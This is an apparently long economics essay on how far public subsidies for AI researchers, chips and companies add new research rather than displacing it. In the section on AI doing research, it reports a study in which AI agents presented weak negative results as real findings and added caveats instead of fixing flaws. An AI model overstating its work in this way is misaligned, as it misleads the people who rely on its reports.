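In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 500 leave and 500 join each year. Pay rises by 25 percent, and once the extra students have finished training, the number of new graduates doubles to 1,000 a year. In the first year of larger classes, the field grows by 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.2. After ten such years it is about 40 percent larger, even though more people leave each year as the field grows, and the elasticity is 1.6. An economist who measures the effect of a policy after two years can therefore reach a very different estimate from one who measures it after ten.

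The $100 million federal fellowship for accelerated doctorates is small on this scale. If each student cost $50,000 a year for four years, the program would support 500 people, some of whom would have done a doctorate anyway.

Expansion can also exceed demand. The two largest petroleum engineering departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, limited their growth because they feared that jobs would disappear before the students graduated. Other universities expanded instead, so their caution made little difference to the total. A government that pays for AI doctorates today is similarly betting on demand for researchers in the 2030s, which is harder to predict because nobody knows how much research AI systems will be doing by then.

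### People who can lead a frontier project

A general shortage of researchers is a separate problem from a shortage of people who can direct the most advanced projects. The top 1 percent of AI researchers in American industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation. In universities, the figure rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Average pay in industry grew far more slowly than pay at the top, as one would expect if engineers were fairly easy to add and leaders were not. The same would happen if good leaders had become more valuable because each one now directs more staff and more chips.

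These figures probably understate today's gap, because they end in 2021, before the companies' recent bidding for staff, and leave out unexercised share options.

Salaries alone can't quickly produce more people who have run large training projects, because people learn that by doing it and few labs can afford such projects. Public money for computing might eventually let more people learn to lead them. The median age of the best-paid tenth of AI researchers in industry fell from 44 to 41, which is some evidence that new people can join this group. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was new enough that long experience of older methods counted for less.

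If the supply of leaders is fixed and companies will pay almost anything to keep theirs, hiring even a few becomes very expensive, and each one hired still has to leave another employer. With a demand elasticity of 0.1 and private labs employing 90 percent of the leaders, pay has to rise by about 11 percent for a public lab to hire 1 percent of them.

A possible exception is a leader whose present employer isn't using them. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper, described by the International Center for Law & Economics, that large companies sometimes keep top researchers idle so that rivals can't have them. Society would lose very little research if someone else hired such a person. The center is sceptical and suspects that economists are too quick to offer monopoly as an explanation. An outsider would also struggle to tell an idle researcher from one working on something secret.

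### How many of the new posts add a researcher

The table below applies the earlier formula to an elasticity for each horizon, again assuming that private labs employ 90 percent of the field and that the demand elasticity is 1.

No study has estimated the elasticity for AI researchers at each horizon, so the ranges are judgements from the evidence above.

| Time since the posts opened | Elasticity, wider pool | Researchers added per 100 posts | Elasticity, project leaders | Leaders added per 100 posts |
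|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0–0.1 | 0–10 | 0 | 0 |
| About three years | 0.3–1 | 25–53 | 0–0.1 | 0–10 |
| About ten years | 1–2 | 53–69 | 0.3–1 | 25–53 |

The last two columns have the weakest support, because hardly anyone has studied how project leaders emerge. The table also counts immigrants as additions, so worldwide figures would be lower. The share of researchers in private labs affects the results less. Akcigit and colleagues put 68 percent of American AI researchers in industry in 2019, and using that share instead of 90 percent raises one figure from 10 to 13 and another from 69 to 75.

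A three-year grant therefore spends most of its money while displacement is at its worst, and ends about when the extra graduates arrive.

### Moves from universities to companies

Universities train most researchers and lose many of them to companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) measured these moves and studied their causes and possible consequences. According to a summary by Miserocchi and colleagues, it found that researchers who went to industry gained citations only temporarily. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and others, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

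In the American census data, the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 percent around the start of the 2010s to 3.4 percent by 2021. About 70 percent of those who left were still in industry five years later. The change is larger among people starting their careers. In 2005, 61 percent of computer science researchers with doctorates were working in academia three years after graduating, compared with 47 percent in 2020, according to Miserocchi and colleagues.

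People who move publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics who changed universities, and found that three years after moving they wrote 64 percent fewer papers than would otherwise have been expected. Their patents rose by 530 percent, though few of them had patented anything before. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship. After five years, the first group's AI papers had fallen by about 46 percent relative to the second's, and their papers in other areas of computer science by 65 percent.

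They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year this way. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough, partly because researchers may publish more just before a move to attract an offer. Researchers on the tenure track also have to publish to keep their jobs, so some of the lost papers may have had little value. Those who joined big companies went on to produce more highly cited AI papers but fewer highly cited papers in other areas. A researcher may well do as much research at a company as at a university but make less of it public.

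There is stronger evidence of an effect on students. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that AI professors fully or partially left North American universities 211 times between 2004 and 2018, or only about 14 times a year. In 149 cases the professor took a job in industry, and in 62 the professor founded a start-up. But where the loss of tenured professors was larger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between universities and years), about 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies, and those companies' early funding was about 20 percent lower, a drop of $1.66 million.

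Gofman and Jin think the students learned less. The effect came from departures four to six years before graduation, mostly before the students arrived, and not from those in the last three years, when students had already had some teaching from the professor. Start-ups in other areas of information technology didn't suffer, so a general decline at the university is an unlikely cause. But founding a company isn't the same as doing research, and Gofman and Jin found no sign that the departures made it harder for universities to attract talented doctoral students. Their study is good evidence that losing professors harms teaching, but weaker evidence that it will reduce the number of future researchers.

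### Keeping people or training them for companies

A government could try to slow these moves to industry by raising university pay. Matching industry pay for the top 1 percent would cost an extra $1.5 million per person each year. For the average man in the 2011–2021 data, the gap was $65,000. That overstates the gap for permanent staff, because the university average includes doctoral students and part-time teachers.

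A raise for all academics would mostly go to people who would have stayed anyway. Paying 100 academics an extra $65,000 each costs $6.5 million a year. Only three or four of them would have left that year, so even if the raise stopped every departure, it would cost about $1.9 million per departure prevented. Researchers under 40 leave about twice as often as the average, so a raise aimed at them would be better value, but still poor.

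Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities should not compete with technology companies on pay. It warns that bidding for stars would add to inequality within science, and proposes giving more power to junior researchers with few resources. On cost alone this seems right, because the money that would keep one star for a year could raise the pay of more than 20 ordinary researchers to industry levels.

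The alternative is to accept that companies will hire many of the people trained with public money. Suppose a government pays for 100 doctoral places lasting five years each, so that 20 students finish every year. If they follow the recent pattern, about 11 of the 20 will be working outside academia three years later, but new students will have filled their doctoral places. The field gains the researchers who would not have trained without the money, whichever employers they choose. A senior public post adds much less to the total number of researchers unless the person in it also teaches.

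Research activity isn't lost when companies hire publicly trained researchers. The arrangement can still be a bad deal for taxpayers, who pay to train the company's staff, and it can mean fewer published findings. If the graduates emigrate, the country that trained them loses their work. A funder that wants more AI research of any kind has still met its goal, but one that wants open research should count the hiring as a partial failure.

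### When AI systems do some of the research

The discussion so far assumes that only people do research, which is becoming less true. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its software.

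A company can hand over a large share of its tasks to AI and still depend on people for the ones that decide whether a project succeeds, so the 26 percent does not mean that a quarter fewer researchers are needed. The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code, but said it was unclear how much productivity had really risen. The evidence also comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic report, which used a different measure, for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and a framing that made the answers hard to trust.

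An independent test found a sharp difference between two kinds of research work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks with computer tools. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for chips. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

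The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers pointed out the problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to spend it. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

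Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and newer models may do better. But the result fits Anthropic's description of its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the constraint.

To see why that constraint matters, suppose a project takes a person 80 hours of engineering and 20 hours of choosing what to test and judging the results. If agents do all the engineering, the person can finish five projects in the 100 hours one used to take. If checking the agents' work adds 30 hours per project, the person can finish only two.

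AI agents could make the supply of engineering labour for AI research much more elastic. A newly funded lab that needs more code can rent agents by the hour instead of waiting for graduates or outbidding a rival for engineers, and companies may be more willing to lose engineers if agents can replace them. Both effects would reduce how much engineering work funding displaces from other labs, well before AI systems can do whole projects alone.

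The people who choose the projects would become scarcer, at least for a while. Each of them could direct more work, so companies would compete harder to keep them and a public lab would have to pay more to hire them. If companies also hired fewer juniors, fewer engineers would get the experience they need to become leaders.

Agents also run on the same chips that labs use for training and experiments, so a grant spent on agents may draw computing time, rather than engineers, away from a rival lab.

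## How far the supply of computing power responds to subsidies

A publicly funded lab needs more chips to run more AI agents or train more models, and in 2026 some of the companies that make the parts couldn't meet demand. How much computing power a subsidy adds depends on how fast those suppliers can expand, and the slowest step in production sets the limit.

### From chip plants to electricity

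Companies such as Nvidia design AI processors but have other companies make them. According to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), every leading AI chip is made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that etches processors onto discs of silicon called wafers. Each processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, a manufacturer builds them into servers, and a data centre houses, cools and powers the servers.

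A processor is useless without all of this, so the scarcest link sets the total:

processors in use = the smallest of (processors made, processors with memory, processors with electricity)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year TSMC makes 10 million processors, memory makers can equip 8 million of them, and data centres can power 9 million. Only 8 million processors would run. A subsidy that provides memory for another million would raise the total to 9 million, but a subsidy that only provides electricity for another million would leave it unchanged.

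Memory seems to be the scarcest input at the moment. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, as Ganglani reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). SK Hynix has an obvious interest in telling customers that memory will stay scarce. But its operating profit was 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), which would be very hard to achieve in a market with spare capacity. The bank UBS is more cautious, expecting a shortage of DRAM, the main type of working memory, until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026).

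New memory plants take years to build. In March the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the supply of memory wafers was more than 20 percent below demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). Memory makers can respond sooner, and have been, by switching production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The research firm Gartner expected the resulting price rises to help cut shipments of personal computers by 10.4 percent and smartphones by 8.4 percent in 2026. The supply of AI memory is therefore more elastic than total memory supply, because some of the increase comes at the expense of phones and laptops.

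TSMC is expanding too, with nearly 25 building projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October earnings call. TSMC also announced another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which it expects to start volume production in the first half of 2028.

Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server and cooling. At that rate, 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. Ganglani reports that bottlenecks in data-centre construction are one reason investors fear a slowdown in AI spending. If the supply of buildings and electricity falls far enough behind the supply of chips, they will replace memory as the scarcest input.

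The shortage doesn't affect every company equally. In July TechCentral mentioned reports that Meta was looking to sell excess computing capacity. A government could increase the amount of computing power in use, without anyone making more chips, by renting machines that would otherwise sit idle.

### Buying now and committing in advance

A government that buys chips from this year's output mostly takes them from other buyers. The earlier formula for researchers, e/(e + s·d), also applies to chips. If private buyers take nearly all of them (s = 1) and cut their purchases by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent (d = 1), a supply elasticity (e) of 0.1 means that only 9 of every 100 chips the government buys are additional. If the supply elasticity reaches 2 once new plants open, 67 of every 100 are additional. No study has measured either elasticity for AI chips, so both figures are only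 illustrations.

The higher figure also requires the government to keep buying. A manufacturer won't build a plant for 2030 because of a single order in 2026 unless it expects more orders.

Long-term contracts affect who loses chips when a government buys them. Evertiq reports that SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers, including the large cloud companies. These agreements typically last five years and keep prices within an agreed range. Buyers without one have to compete for what is left. If a maker produces 100 units and has promised 60, a government that buys 4 takes 4 percent of the output but 10 percent of the 40 left for buyers without contracts. Its purchase is therefore more likely to displace smaller companies and universities than the cloud companies whose computing power it may want to match.

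An *advance commitment* is a promise to buy future output, and it can make a plant worth building. Suppose a plant costs $10 billion and will earn $15 billion if the AI boom continues or $4 billion if it ends. If the company thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to earn $9.5 billion and doesn't build. If the government guarantees earnings of at least $6 billion, expected earnings rise to $10.5 billion and the company builds. The guarantee costs the government $2 billion if the boom ends and nothing if it continues, an average of $1 billion.

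However, if the maker puts the chance of a continued boom at 60 percent, it expects to earn $10.6 billion without a guarantee. It would build anyway, so the guarantee would be deadweight.

SK Hynix in 2026 looks more like the second case. According to Ganglani, it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year and return 100 trillion won to shareholders, so it isn't held back by a lack of money. Private customers already make advance commitments, and S&P Global (2026) links the company's higher investment plans to them. A government that made a similar commitment might only get its order filled ahead of other customers' orders.

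That could change quickly. SK Hynix's shares have fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, and the company says it will be flexible about the scale and timing of its investment. Because of market conditions, it has also dropped a share sale meant to pay for expansion at Solidigm, its American storage-chip subsidiary. A public guarantee would add the most to supply if private buyers began to pull out, but it would also cost the most then.

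As long as chipmakers have plenty of money, a government may do more to increase supply by removing physical obstacles than by giving them more. SK Hynix's chief executive told TechCentral that the company looks for sites with enough land, electricity, water and skilled workers. A government can speed up a grid connection or train technicians without taking chips from other buyers.

### What the national schemes buy

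Most national schemes aim to give researchers access to computing rather than to increase the world's supply. They differ in where they get it.

| Scheme | Source of the computing | Likely effect on total computing |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Existing public machines and company donations | Small, unless the machines were idle |
| UK AI Research Resource | New public machines | Small at first, as other buyers get fewer chips |
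| EU AI factories | New and upgraded public machines | Small at first, for the same reason |
| EU AI gigafactories | New data centres with private partners | Possibly larger, if big orders lead makers to expand |
| South Korea's memory plan | New chip plants | None until the plants open, then potentially large |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation (NSF) in January 2024. In its first two and a half years, it connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and AI models, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The count had passed 400 after 18 months, so more than half joined in the last year or so. But the count doesn't measure how much computing each one received, or what they would have used without NAIRR.

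Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a single national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the award to acquire or operate the hardware researchers use for their work. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners supported the pilot, and the private partners contributed computing, models and other resources in kind.

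The best public estimate, made in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the pilot's initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100 chips. Many of the machines were already almost fully used for other scientific work. Summit, an ageing supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made up 87.5 percent of the capacity and was due to shut down that October. The rest was equivalent to only about 600 H100s, at a time when Meta planned to buy 350,000.

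AI projects in the early NAIRR pilot could use the machines for only part of the time. CSET estimated that these projects had received enough computing to train a model like GPT-3.5 once. By its figures, that is about 3 percent of what the machines could have done in a year at full speed, although the estimate leaves out some hours not yet assigned to a particular system. The figures show that the early scheme mainly moved hours on busy machines from other sciences to AI. The pilot has since added resources, so they don't describe its current state.

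The company donations are harder to judge because, as with the pledges to the Genesis Mission, donated machine time adds to total use only if it would otherwise have been idle. Donated computing also needs public money to be useful. According to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*, the NSF paid the San Diego centre for technical support so that NAIRR researchers could use Nvidia's cloud.

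NAIRR may get more new hardware from elsewhere in the NSF's budget. Bruch reports that a large computing facility led by the Texas centre will provide machines for NAIRR users, and NSF plans to connect NAIRR with regional computing hubs. In 2025, FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had yet to authorise a full-scale version of NAIRR.

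Britain has mainly bought new machines. The largest in its AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That year the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which leaves enough time for advance orders to influence what chip makers build.

The European Union runs its scheme through EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers and has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*). Its AI factories combine new or upgraded supercomputers with support for researchers and start-ups, and the EU had selected 19 of them by late 2025. The gigafactories, planned in 2025 as joint projects with private investors, would have around 100,000 advanced chips each. EuroHPC's seven-year budget is a tenth of SK Hynix's revenue in one quarter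 of 2026. Public research purchases on this scale can matter a great deal to the researchers who use the machines but are unlikely to change how many chips the world produces.

South Korea's plan is different because it aims to double the country's memory production within five years. Samsung and SK Hynix are to invest 400 trillion won (about $266 billion) each in plants in the south-west, TechCentral reports. This directly addresses the scarcest part of the supply chain, though it doesn't give any researcher access to a machine. It isn't clear how much the two companies would have built without the government. Some investors worry that the plan leaves the companies exposed if demand falls, which is weak evidence that the plan goes further than their shareholders would have chosen.

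### Whether access produces more research

The strongest evidence comes from before the current AI boom. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studies XSEDE, an NSF programme that gave American scientists time on a network of supercomputers until 2022. Better projects usually get more computing, which can bias estimates of computing's effect, but XSEDE's unusual way of dividing its machines largely removes this bias.

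Each quarter, a committee of scientists judged how much computing every project needed, without knowing how much was available. Requests always exceeded supply, so staff then used a formula to cut the recommended amounts. How much a project lost depended on how much everyone else needed that quarter, which had nothing to do with the project's own quality. The formula also favoured projects with NSF funding, and Boudou and McKeon adjust for that. In simplified form, their equation is:

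ln(papers) = b × (computing received / computing needed) + controls

The controls include the amount the committee recommended, the NSF's share of the project's funding, the scientific field and the starting year. The estimate therefore compares projects with similar needs in the same field and year, some of which happened to face deeper cuts.

Among 711 projects that began between 2015 and 2022, receiving 10 percentage points more of the computing they needed led to about 15 percent more papers. Scientists with more computing also worked on ideas that other XSEDE users had studied about 5 percent less, and their average paper covered a wider range of ideas. Their most exploratory papers moved further from their own earlier work. Journal quality and average citations didn't change detectably, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations.

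Papers rose by 15 percent, which is surprisingly large because the average project already received 90 percent of the computing it needed, so 10 percentage points more is an increase of only about 11 percent. Some projects may need a minimum amount of computing to produce anything worth publishing. But the study counts only papers that acknowledge XSEDE or that scientists reported to it. Scientists who received more XSEDE time might have moved work there from university machines, which would raise the count even if their total output stayed the same. Boudou and McKeon argue that few scientists had a good alternative, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

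XSEDE also divided a fixed supply, so extra hours for one project meant fewer for others. The study shows what computing is worth to a scientist who is short of it, but it doesn't show that the programme increased the total. The programme's largest fields were materials research and biophysics, and AI researchers may respond differently.

The studies of AI papers are only correlational. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 foundation model papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and includes a survey of 229 lead authors. Accepted papers used a median of four graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Institutions with more total processing power tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, but the number of GPUs alone was only modestly correlated with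 citations.

Those figures rest on incomplete reporting. Only about 17 percent of the papers gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared some papers with their authors' survey answers and found that 46 percent of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out. Well-funded institutions also have better-known researchers and larger networks, which could explain both their computing power and their citations.

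In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (August 2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and found a weaker link between computing power and citations. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the 20 percent with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the total GPU capability each year but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, they found that papers with ten times as much GPU capability ranked just 3.5 points higher for citations on a scale of 0 to 100.

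Computing may matter more than this result suggests. Chen and colleagues measured the size of the largest machine each paper reported, not how long the authors used it. Their sample also contains only accepted papers. A team with one GPU probably needs an unusually good idea to get accepted, so the small-budget papers in the sample may be better than average in other ways, which would hide part of the benefit of computing. Papers that nobody could afford to write aren't in the data at all. More computing could lead to many more papers, as it seems to have done at XSEDE, without making each published paper much more influential.

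Bianchini and colleagues studied novelty in more than five million AI papers from all fields. They estimate that papers combining AI with supercomputers had a 16 percent chance of introducing a new term that later papers reused, compared with 7 to 8 percent for papers using only one of the two and about 5 percent for papers using neither. This fits the finding that XSEDE users with more computing tried less common topics. But Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable researchers may have adopted these tools first.

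### Moving chips to where they are scarce

If the number of chips is fixed, moving some from a large company to a university can still increase what researchers discover. The argument depends on *diminishing returns*, meaning that each extra chip helps a team less than the one before. A simple model is:

value of research = B × √(researchers × chips)

Here B measures how valuable the research is for a given number of people and chips. The value of one more chip is then:

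B / (2 × √(chips per researcher))

The projects that Hao and colleagues surveyed had a median of four contributors, and the median paper used four GPUs, or about one per person. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Suppose a company has 100 chips per researcher (an invented figure) and a university group has one. If B is the same for both, an extra chip is worth ten times as much at the university.

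Much of this advantage comes from using a square root, which amounts to assuming that returns diminish quickly. If they diminish slowly, with the value of research rising as the number of chips to the power of 0.9, an extra chip is worth only about 1.6 times as much at the university. Some experiments also need thousands of chips at once. Giving four more chips to each of a thousand university groups won't let any of them run such an experiment, though it could help them with many smaller ones.

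The company may also use chips better because it has more experienced staff, better software or more data. If its B is ten times as high, moving a chip gains nothing. But as with public research posts, a university's B may be higher because it publishes its results. Universities also need engineers to keep the machines running, which is one reason the technical support in NAIRR matters.

The company might have used the chip to answer customers' questions rather than for research. In that case, total research rises even if the university uses the chip fairly badly, but customers get slower service or pay higher prices. A study of research output would not measure those effects.

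The gain also depends on whether the chips come from the company. At XSEDE, public machines moved computing between scientists, most of them at universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of the users of such national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A scheme with this pattern of use will give much of its computing to people who already have more of it than most academics.

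A government that buys chips on the open market may take them from other universities and small firms rather than from the largest companies, which have long-term contracts. In the square-root example, a chip is worth 1 at the company and 10 at the university, so moving it there gains 9. The average gain falls to 4.5 if half of the chips come from other universities that are just as short of them, and to zero if all of them do.

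## Whether subsidies to AI companies create new work or move it between firms and countries

The computing schemes described above mostly serve researchers. Governments also support AI companies directly, by investing in them, buying their products, paying part of their computing costs or helping them build data centres. How much new work this pays for depends heavily on whether the company was short of money.

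Suppose a start-up has five good projects that cost $2 million each. Investors can't judge its technology, so they give it only $4 million, which pays for two projects. A $4 million grant pays for two more, and none of it goes to work the start-up would have done anyway.

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, may be able to raise money for every project it expects to be profitable. An unconditional grant doesn't make the projects the company rejected any more profitable, so it would do the same research as before and keep the money.

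A subsidy that covers a share of research costs has more effect, because it makes some projects worth doing that a company would otherwise reject. But it also pays for research the company had already planned. Suppose the company plans to spend $20 billion on research, the government offers to pay 10 percent of its research costs, and the company adds $1 billion of projects in response. The subsidy costs $2.1 billion and adds $1 billion of research, or about 48 cents per public dollar. The company's own spending falls from $20 billion to $18.9 billion.

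Real companies don't fit these two cases perfectly. Investors may have turned the start-up down because its ideas were bad, and a rich developer may still be waiting for electricity or a building permit. But the largest companies in 2026 are closer to the second case. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that American technology giants are spending 20 times as much as the EU's programme for large AI data centres, whose €30 billion includes private money.

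### Chinese government venture capital

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied 1,863 Chinese government venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies on behalf of national or local governments. Most of the money passes through other funds first, so they followed ownership records through up to four layers to find the companies that received it. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. This count uses a broad definition of an AI firm, which includes any company whose registered description contains a term such as "big data" or "automation".

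The government funds chose firms with weaker records than private funds did. Before receiving their first investment, privately backed firms had produced about three times as much major AI software as government-backed firms. Software output at the government-backed firms had then grown around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than at the privately backed firms.

Firms that start with very little can grow faster in percentage terms while adding fewer products. For example, a hypothetical firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to twelve grows by 300 percent but adds nine products instead of five. In the Chinese data, the privately backed firms still produced more software in total.

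The government-backed firms also did better than AI firms with no venture capital, even after adjusting for earlier differences. Beraja and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against the idea that officials mostly waste the money or give it to friends. It is weaker evidence that the money caused the growth, because the funds may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway.

A total of 4,115 AI firms received money from both government and private funds. The government invested first in about 71 percent of cases, a figure that appears to cover the 3,600 firms founded after 2010. Investing first doesn't prove that public money drew in private money. If government funds usually invest in a firm's second year and private funds in its fourth, the government will nearly always come first, even if private investors ignore its choices. The firms that government funds choose have weaker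 records, which suggests that these funds do invest at an earlier stage.

The 71 percent also leaves out firms with no recorded private venture investment, which made up more than half of the 9,623 firms with government money. A private fund that invests in one AI firm after the government does may have passed over another, as in the earlier example of an investor choosing between a grant winner and a runner-up.

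Beraja and colleagues have better evidence of influence from comparing types of government investment. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in a firm directly than when its money had reached the firm through another fund. The difference was larger among firms that had produced little software. The researchers conclude that private investors respond to the government's choice of firm, not to the money itself.

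With the European grants described earlier, by contrast, an official seal of approval without money did not help firms. The difference may be because a Chinese firm's prospects depend more on government policy, so investors want to know which firms officials favour. But if that is what investors learn from direct government investments, private money may be moving from firms without official support to equally good firms that have it. Direct investments may also have gone to firms that were more promising in ways the data don't show.

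Public investment probably adds the most activity in China's poorer provinces. Private funds cluster along the rich coast and are almost absent from some inland provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly. Restrictions on moving within China prevent some founders from going where the investors are, so a local government fund is less likely to replace a private one. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed to judge whether the government funds' results justify their cost.

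### Paying companies in data

A government can also give a company data that nobody else has. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. These companies process surveillance video for the agencies and may be able to use the video, or the algorithms they trained on it, in commercial products such as recognition systems for shops.

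Comparing companies that won contracts with companies that didn't would not isolate the effect of data, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. The study therefore compares contract winners with each other. It counts a contract as data-rich if the agency's area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras than the median area, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form:

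effect of data = change in software after a data-rich contract − change in software after a data-scarce contract

Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about two more commercial software products than a data-scarce one. Firms with the two types of contract had followed similar trends beforehand. Beraja and colleagues found that the other explanations they tested, including better access to capital and closer ties to local officials, didn't account for the result.

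Companies with data-rich government contracts produced more government software, and their commercial output also rose, although the contracts could have reduced it by keeping engineers busy on government products. The same video can help train both a police system and a shop system, even though an engineer can't build both at the same time. Data can therefore add to a company's work without taking anything from another company, which is rarely true of staff or chips.

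The results don't show that the contracts increased the industry's total output, because companies with data-rich contracts may have taken commercial customers from the others. A government could avoid giving some companies an advantage by sharing its data with all of them, but sharing video of people's faces that widely would seriously invade their privacy. In the 2021 version of *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, Beraja and colleagues warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation, crowd out resources and infringe civil liberties.

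### Who ends up with the money

A company that receives a subsidy may not keep it, because its suppliers can respond by raising their prices. Two theoretical models show how this could happen in AI.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a developer that sells access to its AI model to a business, which adapts the model for its own customers. In the second of two periods, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee. The established developer chooses whether to charge a high or low fee per use and how open to be, for example by publishing tools and documentation. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt, but some of what it publishes does the same for the rival's model. The business's experience with the first model makes staying with it cheaper. The business considers only its current profit.

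Now suppose the government pays the business a subsidy for each use:

net price per use = developer's fee − subsidy

If the fee doesn't change, the business keeps the whole subsidy, but the fee may well change. Without a subsidy, a developer may charge the low fee so that the business uses its model a lot, gains experience with it and stays. The subsidy increases use under either fee, and each extra use earns the developer more under the high fee, so the developer may switch to the high fee.

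In Xu and colleagues' numerical example, the two fees are 0.8 and 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the developer switches to the high fee, the business's net price rises from 0.8 to 2.0. The developer also becomes less open, so adaptation costs more. Solving the equations for a typical case of this kind gives a fall in use of about 40 percent in the first period. The business and its customers are worse off, and society loses even before counting the cost of the subsidy.

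When experience with a model matters less, the developer may instead respond to the subsidy by becoming fully open and letting the business go to the rival in the second period. Both developers, the business and its customers then gain, but their gains may not cover the public cost.

In the example, the harmful response occurs in about 3 percent of the range of values that the model allows for the importance of experience, and the helpful one in about 6 percent. Over the rest of the range, the developer doesn't change its strategy and the business keeps the full subsidy. But the developer in the example has only two fees to choose from, while a real developer could raise its price slightly and take part of the subsidy.

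*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a single AI developer that serves two competing companies. The companies pay the developer to fine-tune its model (train it further on their own data) and pay again whenever their customers use the result. More data makes a better product, but the developer's computing costs and the companies' data preparation costs both rise with the square of the amount used. The government subsidizes the developer by paying a share of its computing costs for fine-tuning.

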